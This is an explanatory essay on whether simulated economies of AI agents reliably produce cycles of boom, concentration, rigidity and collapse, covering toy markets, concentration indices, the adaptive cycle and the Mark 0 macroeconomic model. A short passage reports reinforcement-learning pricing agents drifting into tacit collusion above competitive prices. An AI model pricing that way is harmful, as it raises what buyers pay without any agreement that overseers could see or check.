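# Cycles of concentration and collapse in economies of AI agents

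## Simulated economies and the markets AI agents trade in

In the economic sense, an AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, such as "find me a cheap television", and then buys, sells or bargains for its user without asking at every step. Most agents now run on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how an economy of such agents would function and whether models of human behaviour would predict what the agents do.

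In some simulated economies of independent agents, trade booms, a few firms take control, those firms stop adapting, the economy collapses, and the cycle starts again. The important questions are how reliably simulations produce this cycle, what drives each phase, and whether any of it carries over to markets where LLMs set prices, trade or negotiate. Most of the evidence has to come from simulations, because the real markets are too new to show a cycle that might take years. In December 2026, an economist at the payment company Stripe, quoted in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), called shopping by agent "a three-month-old technology".

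### One round of a toy market

An agent-based model (ABM) is a simulation in which the modeller writes many separate agents that follow rules or learn, lets them interact, and measures the economy-wide results. Axtell and Farmer explain in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that the modeller does not specify those results in advance.

In a hypothetical market, five sellers offer bottled water to a hundred buyers who each want one bottle per round. Last round, all five sellers charged the same price and sold twenty bottles each. At the start of the new round, each seller checks its cash and unsold stock, then sets a price. Axtell and Farmer give the example of a rule that cuts the price by 5 per cent whenever inventory exceeds a target. In this market, the cut instead grows with the surplus, so the sellers, who each have a different amount of unsold stock, post five different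 prices.

Next, each buyer compares two sellers and buys from the cheaper one, with ten buyers for each of the ten possible pairs. The cheapest seller appears in four pairs, wins them all and sells forty bottles. The others sell thirty, twenty, ten and none. The program then updates the accounts, adding takings and subtracting rent and the cost of new stock. The seller with no customers cannot pay its rent and fails. Before the next round, an entry rule determines whether a newcomer replaces it. The rule might admit a new seller whenever average profit passes some threshold.

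A single round turned five equal sellers into four unequal ones, although none of the rules refers to concentration. The rules also don't determine what happens next. The leader has cleared its surplus, so its price goes back up and another seller may lead the next round. If the modeller gives the largest seller lower costs per bottle, its lead may become self-reinforcing. If the modeller leaves out entry, sellers can only disappear. Once one seller remains, the model can never leave that condition, which modellers call an absorbing state, so a permanent monopoly in such a model is partly a result of leaving out entry.

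Axtell and Farmer treat each run of a simulation as a sufficiency theorem: if agents start in certain states and behave in certain ways, they reach a definite new state after some number of interactions. The same starting point and random seed (the number that fixes the program's chance events) always give the same history. One run that ends in collapse therefore proves that its rules can produce a collapse, but learning how often they do takes many runs with different seeds and settings. A run doesn't show whether real firms follow those rules, and Axtell and Farmer say that models that identify individual behaviour from detailed data are still in their infancy.

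### Measuring concentration and price

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Before the toy round, five equal sellers gave 5 × 20² = 2,000. Afterwards the shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the index was 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Because the shares are squared, the largest seller accounts for more than half of the 3,000.

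The HHI doesn't depend on which seller holds which share. If the seller with 40 per cent and the seller with 10 per cent swap shares, the HHI is still 3,000, so a market with a new leader every year can have the same score as one with a permanent leader. Showing that incumbents are entrenched also requires a record of which sellers held the largest shares over time.

Prices need a yardstick too, and two sellers are enough to construct one. Say each bottle costs 2 to supply, and the two brands differ enough that some customers will pay extra for their favourite. Each seller's sales are

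q₁ = 14 − 2p₁ + p₂,

where p₁ is its own price and p₂ its rival's. If both charge 6, each sells 8 bottles at a margin of 4 and earns 32. A seller that moves alone to 5 earns 30, and one that moves alone to 7 also earns 30. So 6 is the competitive price: neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. If the two maximised their joint profit they would both charge 8, sell 6 bottles each and earn 36 apiece. That is the monopoly price, and it is fragile. While the rival stays at 8, a seller that drops to 6.50 earns 40.50 and leaves the rival with 27. When sellers nonetheless keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, economists speak of tacit collusion.

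In this example the sellers choose prices and the customers decide how much each one sells, which economists call Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition the sellers choose quantities, and the price adjusts until everything sells. With the same customers and costs, each Cournot seller would bring 7.2 bottles and the price would settle at 6.80. The results differ because a Bertrand seller treats its rival's price as fixed, so it can win customers by cutting its own. A Cournot seller treats its rival's quantity as fixed and expects those bottles to sell at whatever price the market sets, so bringing more bottles mainly lowers the price, and both sellers hold back. The difference is larger when the goods are identical, because two Bertrand sellers with the same costs undercut each other until the price equals cost, while the price stays above cost with two Cournot sellers.

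So a price of 6.80 is normal under competition in one market but a possible sign of collusion in the other. Reports of "high" prices among AI sellers mean little without knowing which market the sellers were in.

### Fixed rules, reinforcement learning and language models

The water sellers followed fixed rules. Such agents take very little computing power, and the modeller can trace an odd result by changing one rule and running the model again. This makes them useful for studying market structure, such as which costs and entry conditions make a market concentrate. But a fixed-rule seller never finds a strategy that the modeller did not write. People also adapt when policy changes, so rules that fit their old behaviour may poorly predict how they would respond to a new policy, such as an antitrust law. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates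 that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) applies it to traditional agent-based models.

A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a pricing strategy. It tries different prices, records the profit from each, and gradually favours the more profitable ones. These agents can develop behaviour nobody programmed, including charging prices above the competitive level. In work that Hadfield and Koh review, the high prices seem to arise because the agent explores too little. It abandons an aggressive move that did badly by chance and never learns that the move would have been profitable. When researchers force more exploration, prices move toward the competitive level. High prices may therefore reflect the learning procedure more than the incentives in the market.

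An LLM agent reads a description of the market, reasons in text and returns an action, often with notes to itself for later rounds. It needs no training in that particular market, and it can respond to a new rule that someone describes to it. However, *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that the language model stays fixed, so the agents do not acquire new strategies or skills that last through the simulation.

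LLMs standing in for people also behave too much alike. Saxena and colleagues took survey answers from 1,000 American households on how they would respond to an unexpected 10 per cent rise or fall in earnings, and put the same questions to LLMs playing households with matching demographics. All but two of the LLMs gave answers so tightly clustered that an even spread over the seven options matched the human answers better. In a second test, on job choices, people shifted gradually from one job to the other as the wage gap changed, while the LLMs switched abruptly. This is a problem for studying booms and collapses, because if every simulated consumer changes behaviour at the same moment, demand will swing sharply for reasons that may have nothing to do with how human consumers behave.

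Cost also limits the size of LLM simulations, most of which hold a few hundred or a thousand agents. Saxena and colleagues propose a newer class of "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of options. The best of these matched the spread of human answers more closely and ran about ten times as fast as the fastest LLM.

The complaint about uniformity is much weaker, however, when the LLM in the simulation represents an LLM in the market. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study groups of AI agents in their own right, not only as simulations of human society. If half the shoppers in a market use the same assistant, a simulation of that market should include their uniformity. But Hadfield and Koh caution that findings about current models may not hold for the next generation, and Lee and colleagues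 observe that two or three agents haggling over a price are too few for market-wide dynamics to appear.

### Agent markets in 2026

The effort to build markets for AI agents is most visible in retail. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a year in which Walmart joined with Google's Gemini assistant and OpenAI launched a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. But when Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

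Orders placed by AI agents can grow very quickly and still be a tiny share of payments. On the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, agents placed 197 times as many orders around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Stripe's figures, which Landymore relays from the *New York Times*, put agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday at $20 million. That is roughly 0.05 per cent of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Both figures can be correct if agents placed almost no orders in 2025.

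This trade is small, but it is already concentrated among the firms that supply the agents. In the last week of November, about ten weeks after Forter first detected Meta's Muse, that agent placed 53 per cent of agent orders on Forter's network. xAI's Grok placed 19 per cent, OpenAI's two agents together placed 20 per cent, Instinct 6 per cent and Google 2 per cent. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,600. One week on one company's network is thin evidence, and these figures don't measure concentration among the shops.

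Agents also pay for data and computing power, often through x402, a protocol that settles each purchase in digital currency on a blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million such payments on one blockchain over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. About 21 per cent of the payments were circular, and another 64 per cent moved between linked accounts. Estimates of independent trade range from $188,000 to $20.3 million. An operator can generate payments at almost no cost because an intermediary covers the fees, so a surge in transactions is weak evidence of a boom.

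Markets with agents on both sides exist mostly as experiments. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had agents buy, sell and haggle over the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents closed 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

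### Two ways of framing an agent economy

Hadfield and Koh offer a reason to expect concentration. Economists have long attributed the limits on firm size to the costs of coordinating people, who share information slowly and may shirk unless managers guard against it. AI agents may largely avoid both problems. They may also lower a firm's costs as it grows, because their work generates data that improves them, and the firm can copy each improvement to all its other agents. The argument is theoretical, and it concerns agents more capable than those that failed Visa's shopping test.

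When agents misjudge what their users want, prices don't change if each consumer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. The errors seem unlikely to be independent where a single assistant places half the orders, since its users probably share its mistakes.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, are more concerned with sudden failure. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They distinguish these economies by whether they were designed or grew without a plan, and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Without deliberate action, they expect a vast, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", an abrupt market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off.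 A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy before anyone had time to intervene. Designers could limit the damage with partly separate markets or a special currency for agents, but permeability depends on the choices of many parties, and no single firm or government controls it.

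## What counts as a recurring cycle, and what counts as evidence for one

In a cycle, each collapse makes room for another boom, so a single crash like the flash crash of 2010 does not count as one. Ecologists proposed a similar account of forests decades before markets for AI agents existed.

### Holling's adaptive cycle

Holling introduced the adaptive cycle in his 1986 chapter *The resilience of terrestrial ecosystems*. After a forest fire, for example, pioneer species colonise the open ground and biomass builds up fast (growth). As the forest matures, growth slows and standing trees hold more of the nutrients (conservation). Then a fire, a drought or an insect outbreak frees those nutrients quickly (release). Soil processes capture some of them, new pioneers arrive (reorganisation), and growth starts again.

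*The adaptive cycle* (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019) describes this cycle with three quantities. Potential is the stock of resources and diversity that gives a system options for the future. Connectedness is how much its parts depend on one another. Resilience is how much disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts into a different kind of behaviour. During the growth and conservation phases, potential and connectedness rise, while resilience falls because tightly linked parts pass disturbances on to each other.

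The economic version, "boom, concentration, rigidity, collapse", divides the cycle differently from Holling's. Concentration and rigidity both fall within his conservation phase, and collapse corresponds to release. The economic version omits reorganisation, although no second boom can happen without it.

Ecologists have watched forests burn and regrow, but the extension of this cycle to other systems began as an analogy. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, trace the word "adaptive" to the image of people who got through a crisis with help from their extended families, which "acted as a metaphor" for how ecosystems and regions work. Sundstrom and Allen go beyond the metaphor and argue that any system of many adapting parts generates the cycle from within, but concede that researchers in several fields adopted the idea despite a lack of evidence in real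 data, with a couple of exceptions.

Much of the support Sundstrom and Allen offer comes from simulations and related theories. For companies they rely on Eric Beinhocker's account, in which many small firms compete, a few grow explosively and dominate for decades, and those few then fail and are replaced by start-ups. This resembles what economists call creative destruction, but it describes firms, and the economy around them can keep growing throughout. They also say that movement through the phases is not rigid or predetermined, which makes the idea hard to refute, since a system that skips a phase still fits.

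### Attempts to measure it

*Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle* (Angeler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on plankton in the Baltic Sea, which bloom every spring and summer, and reported that the data supported all its predictions. But because the seasons change regardless of what the plankton do, a pattern that repeats with them is poor evidence that the system generates its own cycle.

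A marine study, *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, has a different weakness. It used a statistical method to date the reorganisations, then assigned the remaining phases by comparing trends with those the theory predicts. It is hard to see how this procedure could have failed to find the phases.

The most general method comes from zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*. They start with transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series, J, helps to predict the next value of another, I, beyond what I's own past already reveals:

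T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) · log [ p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ) ]

If one seller moves its price up or down at random and a second seller always copies the move a round later, the transfer from the first to the second is one bit. Doing this for every pair gives a network of influence. Writing T for the strength of a link and S for the sum of all links, potential and connectedness are

P = −Σ T · log(T / S)

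C = Σ T · log(T · S / (T_out · T_in)),

where T_out is everything the link's source sends and T_in everything its target receives. Resilience comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix built on the same network and reflects how vulnerable the network is to losing links.

The formula gives high connectedness (C) when influence runs along a few fixed channels, rather than when there are many links. If four sellers form a ring and each influences only the next, by one bit, P and C are both 8 bits. If each seller instead spreads its one bit equally over the other three, there are more links and P rises to about 14.3 bits, but C falls to about 1.7 bits.

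Zu Castell and Schrenk applied the method to a simulation of interacting genotypes, a prairie, and three European economies around the euro crisis, and concluded that the results confirm the cycle's dynamics. But the economic data are thin, with 19 variables per country observed at 12 points in time. Each country has 342 possible links to test, and at the 1 per cent significance level they used, three or four would appear by chance if no variable influenced any other. It is also hard to see four phases happen twice in only 12 observations.

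### A definition that a simulation can fail

The cycle becomes testable once each phase has a mark that a program can look for. For a simulated market like the one with the water sellers, the marks might be these:

| Phase | Mark |
|---|---|
| Boom | Units sold rise by a third or more, and sellers enter faster than they fail |
| Concentration | The HHI passes a set level, and the same sellers stay at the top round after round |
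| Rigidity | Sellers respond less than they did during the boom to the same change in costs |
| Collapse | Units sold, or the number of active sellers, halve in a fraction of the time the boom took |

The exact thresholds are arbitrary, so the modeller has to fix them before looking at the runs.

Rigidity is hard to detect, because sellers in steady conditions have no reason to adjust and may look rigid even if they are able to. In a simulation, unlike a real economy, the modeller can copy the market mid-run without disturbing the original, raise everyone's costs by a tenth in the copy, and compare the response with that of a copy made during the boom. This tests whether prices are rigid. To test market structure, the modeller can add a cheaper newcomer to the copy and see whether it wins customers. To test strategies, the modeller can count how many different ones the sellers still use.

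The phases must then occur in order at least twice. Suppose a market moved among the four phases at random, with each of the other three equally likely to come next. Starting from a boom, it would complete one turn in the right order with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so a run with a hundred booms would contain about one such turn by chance. The probability of two in a row is 1 in 6,561. Real series are less random than this, since output has to rise before it can fall, so turns in the right order occur by chance more often, and two is a bare minimum.

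The last condition is that no outside shock drives the sequence. A change in costs or tastes that no agent caused counts as a shock, but chance inside an agent's decision, such as a price cut of random size, does not, because it is part of the agent's behaviour. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes a model that meets this condition, in which a bank that borrows to invest trades a single asset with a fund that does not borrow. With the random shocks set to zero, booms and crashes still recur about every ten years under some settings. The model does not produce the full four-phase cycle, because it has the same two traders throughout and no market for them to take over.

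Several other patterns look like a cycle if one watches only part of a run. In a shakeout, a young industry fills with sellers and most of them fail, but this happens only once, and output may keep rising. A boom and a wave of failures can also end in a permanent monopoly, in which case the sequence does not repeat.

Jumps between two stable states are harder to tell apart from a true cycle. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, studied a simulated economy that settles into either low or very high unemployment. When its settings are near the boundary between the two, small disturbances can push it back and forth, producing booms and busts. One check is to remove the disturbances, since a true cycle would continue without them, while an economy of this kind would stay in its current state. Another is to see whether collapse becomes more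 likely as a boom goes on. It should if each phase creates the conditions for the next, whereas a jump caused by random noise is about as likely early in a boom as late.

### Why a cycle needs a way back

A market can repeat the sequence only if something restores what was lost in the collapse. With n sellers, the HHI cannot be lower than 10,000/n, its value when all shares are equal. The five water sellers started at 2,000. If no new sellers enter, the lowest possible value rises to 2,500 after one failure, 3,333 after two, and 10,000 after four, so the market cannot return to its starting concentration. Replacing each seller with an LLM might delay the failures but could not reverse them.

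The same reasoning applies to any quantity that can only fall. If sellers copy the most successful strategy and never experiment, the variety of strategies can only shrink. If every boom depletes a resource that does not renew itself, the booms eventually stop. Recovery usually comes from new entrants, new technology or renewed resources. The HHI can also fall without new entrants if a collapse ruins the leader but spares its small rivals, since customers can return to them.

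Gualdi and colleagues built a simplified economy called Mark 0, in which every bankrupt firm has a fixed chance of returning at each step and households' savings pay for the restart. In most of their runs the chance is 10 per cent, so a failed firm waits ten steps on average, or two and a half years if a step represents a quarter. When they reduced the economy to a single firm and removed bankruptcy and revival, it no longer had recurring crises.

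A revival rule also limits what the model can explain. The firms come back because the modellers wrote that rule, so the agents' interaction can explain only why so many firms fail at the same time.

### What "reliably" should mean

A simulation produces the cycle reliably if the cycle still appears with a different random seed, different parameter values, a longer or shorter span of simulated time, or a different modeller.

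Random seeds are the easiest to check, but a few are not enough. If only 37 per cent of runs cycled, three runs would still all cycle about one time in twenty. For twenty runs to all cycle that often, 86 per cent of runs would have to cycle.

Gualdi and colleagues study the effect of parameters with a tool from physics, the phase diagram. The phase diagram for water plots temperature against pressure and shows where water is ice, liquid or vapour. Well inside each region, a small change in temperature or pressure makes little difference. To draw one for an economy, the modeller picks two parameters, runs the simulation at many combinations of their values, discards the early part of each run, and labels the rest as steady growth, permanent slump, recurring crises and so on. Physicists call the regions phases, but "regime" is a safer word for a range of settings here, because "phase" can also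 mean a stage of a cycle.

A map shows whether a cycle occurs across a broad region or only at finely tuned values. It also shows the region's edges, which can be sharp. In the leverage model that Farmer describes, the market goes from complete calm to full-sized crashes as soon as the settings cross the boundary, with no small crashes in between as a warning.

Choosing the two parameters is difficult. Mark 0 has nine besides the number of firms, and ten values of each would make a billion combinations. Gualdi and colleagues found that two had the most effect on the model's behavior: how readily firms hire compared with how readily they fire, and how much debt a firm may carry before it defaults. One of the four regimes on their map of these two parameters had recurring crises. But they drew the map with households bearing the whole cost of bankruptcies, and the crisis regime disappears when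 healthy firms absorb enough of that cost. A two-parameter map can therefore leave out a third parameter that matters just as much. The size of a region on the map also doesn't give the probability of a cycle in the real world, which depends on where actual economies lie on the map.

Maps also take a lot of computation. A grid of 20 by 20 settings with 20 seeds at each takes 8,000 runs. That is feasible when agents follow fixed rules, but with hundreds of LLM agents in every run, researchers will be tempted to report only a handful of settings.

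The length of a run matters because simulated economies can take a long time to settle. Gualdi and colleagues found that even a perfectly stable version of Mark 0 took about 200 steps to reach the steady state, which is 50 years if each step is a quarter. With a shorter run, researchers could mistake the settling-in for a boom or miss the recovery. Gualdi and colleagues conclude that the real rules of behaviour would change over such long periods, so an economy may never reach the state that the simulation settles into.

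Independent models are the hardest of these checks to find. Gualdi and colleagues recoded an older model by Domenico Delli Gatti and collaborators, built a variant that keeps the quantity of money constant, and then simplified that into Mark 0. Employment collapsed suddenly in every version. This is good evidence that no coding quirk caused the collapse, but the versions all derive from the same model, so an assumption they share could still be the cause.

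### Rules that build the result in

Any simulation's result follows from its rules, but a simulation explains little when its rules almost state the result. If a program makes every firm with over half the market stop changing its prices, it will produce rigid monopolies without showing why monopolies become rigid.

An abrupt rule in a model might well cause an abrupt collapse, so one remedy is to replace it with a gradual one. In the older model that Gualdi and colleagues recoded, firms took the full loan they needed at interest rates up to 5 per cent and only 80 per cent of it above that. Gualdi and colleagues made the share borrowed decline gradually as rates rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the collapse was still sudden.

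Farmer helped lead a team that used another safeguard when simulating the housing market in Washington, DC. They set the parameters for each part of the model from data on individual households, loans and sales, without looking at the price history they hoped to reproduce. Farmer admits that a good fit would have been easy if they had been free to adjust the parameters afterwards.

### The forecasting record

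A result can pass all these checks and still be true only of simulations. Axtell and Farmer list forecasting among the challenges agent-based models have yet to overcome, though Farmer's review reports some successes, with figures.

The best-known example is from the pandemic. In May 2020 a team based in Oxford predicted that British GDP would fall by 21.5 per cent in the second quarter, and the eventual figure was 22.1 per cent. Their model followed industries day by day and cut an industry's output whenever it ran short of workers, customers or essential supplies. Farmer acknowledges that the team got lucky in a few places, that the model has no prices or markets, and that in a sense it isn't an agent-based model at all, because no agent in it makes a decision.

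The Washington model simulated up to 100,000 households from 1997 to 2010 and reproduced the housing bubble reasonably well, although its bubble peaked too early and a little too high. Its home ownership rate was around 60 per cent, when the true rate was between 65 and 70. The team published this reconstruction after the crash and used the actual history of interest rates, migration and lending terms as inputs. When they kept lending terms as they were in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared, so by the definition above it came largely from outside the model.

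Farmer says newer agent-based models of whole national economies predict about as well as the best standard models, but leaves open whether they can do better.

This record is respectable, but it provides little evidence about cycles of concentration and collapse, because the models among Farmer's examples that have matched the data most closely don't generate cycles on their own. The upheavals in the pandemic and housing models came from inputs the modellers supplied. The leverage model generates its own crashes, and its ten-year rhythm roughly fits the build-up to 2008, but it was published in 2016, after the crisis.

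### Validating simulations with LLM agents

LLM simulations have an even weaker record. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that identify validation as the field's central unmet challenge, and adds that evaluations often reward agents for expressive behaviour or for finishing a task. An agent can do both well in an economy that resembles no real one. An LLM's fluency probably makes this problem worse, because a simulated shopkeeper who explains a price rise in good English seems realistic even if no real shopkeeper would have raised the price.

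Fan and colleagues offer one reply to the criticism by comparing their simulated economy with regularities found in real ones. Their online society has tens of thousands of LLM agents who study, work, produce and trade. Price changes are usually small and occasionally enormous, as in real markets, and large changes tend to follow large changes. Better-educated agents also tend to be richer (rank correlation 0.648).

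These matches are useful, but they are fairly easy to achieve. Many different mechanisms produce occasional enormous price changes, so reproducing them does little to identify the right one. The link between education and wealth is partly due to the platform's rules, which reserve some occupations for agents who have studied enough. Human users also steer the agents. Fan and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, with 80 agents in each version, but these tested which parts of the agents' design help them pursue their goals, not whether the economy behaves like a real one.

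Another reply draws on Lee and colleagues' case for studying AI agents in their own right. If the real seller is an LLM, the simulated seller doesn't need to resemble a person. But the simulated customers, costs and entry rules may still not resemble the real ones. Researchers could check some of this now, for example by comparing how quickly the same LLM changes its prices after costs rise in the simulation and in a real shop.

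## Boom and collapse in macroeconomic simulations

The best-understood simulated crashes come from models without LLMs, in which firms follow a few fixed rules. Mark 0, a simplified economy studied by Gualdi and colleagues, is a good place to start because its rules are short.

### How firms set prices and output

Mark 0 is based on Mark I, an older model by Delli Gatti and collaborators. In Mark I, firms make a single perishable good, need workers in proportion to their output, and all pay the same fixed wage. A firm that cannot cover its wages borrows from a bank at an interest rate that rises with the firm's debt. Households spend a fixed share of their wealth, and each visits a few firms at random and buys from the cheapest first.

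After each step, a firm checks whether it sold everything and whether its price was above or below the market average. It then changes its output or its price, but never both:

| | Price above average | Price below average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Raise output | Raise price |
| Goods left over | Cut price | Cut output |

The size of each change is random. For instance, a firm that raises its price p sets the new price at p(1 + γξ), where γ is the largest change allowed and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the runs that Gualdi and colleagues report for Mark I, γ was 10 per cent.

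In this economy, unemployment was low while the bank's base interest rate stayed below about 2.1 per cent. Above that rate, output fell almost to nothing. Expensive credit makes firms borrow less than they need, so they cannot hire all the workers they want, but they can still fire as many as they want because firing needs no loan.

Gualdi and colleagues suspected that this difference in speed was the real cause, and built Mark 0 to test the idea. They took out the bank and the interest rate, treated all households as one pool of savings, and gave firms separate speeds for hiring and firing. Write Y for a firm's output, D for the demand it faces, p̄ for the average price, and a prime for next step's value. The rules are then

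if D > Y: Y′ = Y + η₊(D − Y), and if also p < p̄, p′ = p(1 + γξ)

if D < Y: Y′ = Y − η₋(Y − D), and if also p > p̄, p′ = p(1 − γξ).

When demand exceeds a firm's output, the firm hires to close a fraction η₊ of the gap, as long as there are unemployed workers to hire, and raises its price if that price is below average. When demand falls short of output, the firm fires workers to close a fraction η₋ of the gap and cuts its price if that price is above average. Each worker makes one unit and earns a wage of 1. In most runs, households try to spend half of their savings and wages each step.

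### Why faster firing tips the economy

Suppose two firms each make 100 units, and the first faces demand for 110 while the second faces demand for 90. If η₊ is 0.3 and η₋ is 0.5, the first firm hires three workers and the second fires five. The market loses two jobs even though total demand equals total output.

Those two workers no longer earn wages, so households have less to spend in the next step. Because prices keep changing at random, some firms always have too many customers and others too few, and each round of mismatches destroys a few more jobs. Nothing in the rules stops this before employment reaches zero. If the hiring and firing speeds are swapped, the busy firm hires five workers and the slack one fires three, and employment rises until every worker has a job.

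What matters is the ratio R = η₊/η₋. When firms can borrow without limit, unemployment jumps from about 0 to 100 per cent as R falls past a critical value, R_c. For firms that adjust their workforce slowly, Gualdi and colleagues derive the approximation

R_c ≈ 1 − γ(2 + β)² / [2(1 + β)],

where β measures how strongly customers prefer cheaper sellers. With γ = 0.1 and β = 2, R_c is about 0.73. The economy can survive hiring that is somewhat slower than firing, because the random price changes leave average demand slightly above output.

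The asymmetry between hiring and firing does not always produce a sudden jump in unemployment. In *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015), firms hired more slowly and fired faster as their debts grew, and did the reverse when they had cash. Unemployment then rose gradually as R fell, and some people kept their jobs even below R_c. The sudden jump therefore depends on firms ignoring their own debts when they hire.

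In either version this is a collapse without a cycle. An economy below R_c stays depressed unless something outside the rules changes R.

### Adding a debt limit

Recurring crises appear when firms can go bankrupt. In Mark 0, a firm's fragility is its debt divided by its wage bill, which roughly equals its sales. The firm fails when this ratio reaches a limit, Θ, so a high Θ means easy credit. At Θ = 2, a firm that pays 50 in wages each step fails once it owes 100.

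Combining the debt limit with R gives four regimes:

| Regime | Hiring relative to firing | Debt limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | R below R_c | Any | Nearly everyone loses their job, permanently |
| Residual unemployment | R above R_c | Tight | Firms fail at a steady rate, and unemployment can reach about 50 per cent near R_c |
| Endogenous crises | R above R_c | Intermediate | Unemployment is close to zero, with sharp and almost periodic spikes |
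| Full employment | R above R_c | Loose | A few firms fail all the time, and the economy absorbs the losses |

Even the full-employment regime has a mild business cycle. When prices are low, households cannot find everything they want to buy, so they save more than they intended. Those savings keep demand high while prices rise, and prices overshoot. Households then draw down their savings, demand weakens, and prices fall again. The swings in unemployment are small and were nearly the same with 10,000 firms as with a million. These are ordinary downturns, unlike the crisis regime, in which most firms fail within a short time.

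### One crisis, step by step

Just after a recovery, most firms are new, with some cash and no debt, and nearly everyone has a job. Because R is above R_c, firms hire quickly when demand is high and fire slowly when it is low. The fast hiring keeps employment full, but it leaves firms with too many workers, and they make goods that spoil unsold. On average, firms lose money and go into debt.

The total amount of money in Mark 0 is fixed, so whatever firms lose, households gain as savings. During the boom, households' savings grow while firms' debts rise towards the limit. The firms started in similar condition at about the same time, so they approach the limit together.

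Then the weakest firms fail. In the version with the clearest crises, households' savings cover all of the unpaid debt. Households then have less to spend, so the remaining firms sell less and their debts grow faster. More firms reach the limit, households lose more savings, and unemployment rises sharply. The wave of failures ends when most firms have failed. As the revival rule brings them back, again with cash and no debt, their finances become synchronized again and the next boom begins.

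Gualdi, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014), in *Endogenous crisis waves*, reduced this story to a model with almost nothing else in it. Each firm drifts towards bankruptcy with some random movement, and every failure speeds up the drift of the others. If a fraction F of all firms fails in a given step, the survivors' drift is

v = b + kFΘ,

where b is the normal drift and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose there are 100 firms, each can lose 20 before it fails, and each normally loses 0.5 per step. With k = 1.3, one failure raises everyone else's loss to 0.76. Ten failures in one step raise it to 3.1, so a firm that was 3 short of its limit, and had six steps left at the normal pace, fails at once.

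Whether waves form depends on the strength of this feedback, how steady the losses are compared with the random movement, and how quickly failed firms return. The equations accurately predicted the onset of the waves, and a simulation of 100,000 firms behaved the same way. The waves survived when firms past the limit failed at random moments instead of immediately, and when new firms started with slightly different finances. Large enough differences in starting finances stopped the waves.

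This result is stronger evidence than another run of Mark 0 would be, because it shows that the crises don't depend on the details of prices, wages or hiring. They require firms that lose money on average, failures that hurt the surviving firms, and new firms to replace the ones that fail.

### Who pays for a failure

In Mark 0, the modeller can decide who bears the cost of a default. With probability f, the failing firm closes and households lose the money. Otherwise, a healthy firm with enough cash pays the debt, and the failing firm keeps its workers and continues producing. The crises disappear when f is 0.81 or lower, so rescuing about one failing firm in five is enough to prevent them.

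This differs from the reduced model, where passing debts to surviving firms helps cause the waves, probably because the two models give the debt to different firms. In Mark 0, only a firm that can easily afford the rescue takes on the debt, and the rescue also saves jobs. In the reduced model, the debt moves every survivor closer to failure, including those already near the limit.

The crisis regime also disappears if profitable firms pay out at least a quarter of their profits and cash to households instead of letting the money pile up, because the payments support demand.

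However, Gualdi and colleagues obtained these results with fixed wages. When they let wages vary, the crisis regime shrank but did not disappear, and changing f hardly moved its boundaries. Sharing the cost of defaults is therefore a much less reliable way to prevent crises than the fixed-wage results suggest.

In one experiment with emergency credit, the debt limit rose from 2 to 10 whenever unemployment passed 10 per cent. Crises became milder but more frequent, possibly because each one left some of the accumulated debt in place for the next.

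The 2015 version, which adds interest rates and a central bank, shows how a policy meant to calm the economy can cause crises. In one example, unemployment was about 33 per cent without intervention. A central bank that aimed for 5 per cent and adjusted interest rates moderately reduced it to about 7 per cent. When the bank kept the same targets but responded twice as strongly, output and inflation swung violently, in a cycle of about four years if each simulation step represents a month.

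It is hard to judge how much of this would hold in a different model. In *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), Bouchaud, one of Mark 0's creators, describes the map of regimes as extremely robust to changes in the rules. But he warns that the rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally, and that firms, households and above all central banks would stop following them after a true collapse. Mark 0 is therefore a more credible model of how a boom becomes unstable than of what happens after a collapse, including the recovery needed for a cycle.

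### A similar model with the opposite lesson about easy credit

*Good speciation and endogenous business cycles in a constraint satisfaction macroeconomic model* (Sharma, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy of 1,000 agents and 100 products, in which each agent buys some products and sells others. In every round, the model sets the prices that come closest to satisfying all the agents' budgets. Sellers then offer more of whatever is scarce, and buyers want more of whatever is cheap.

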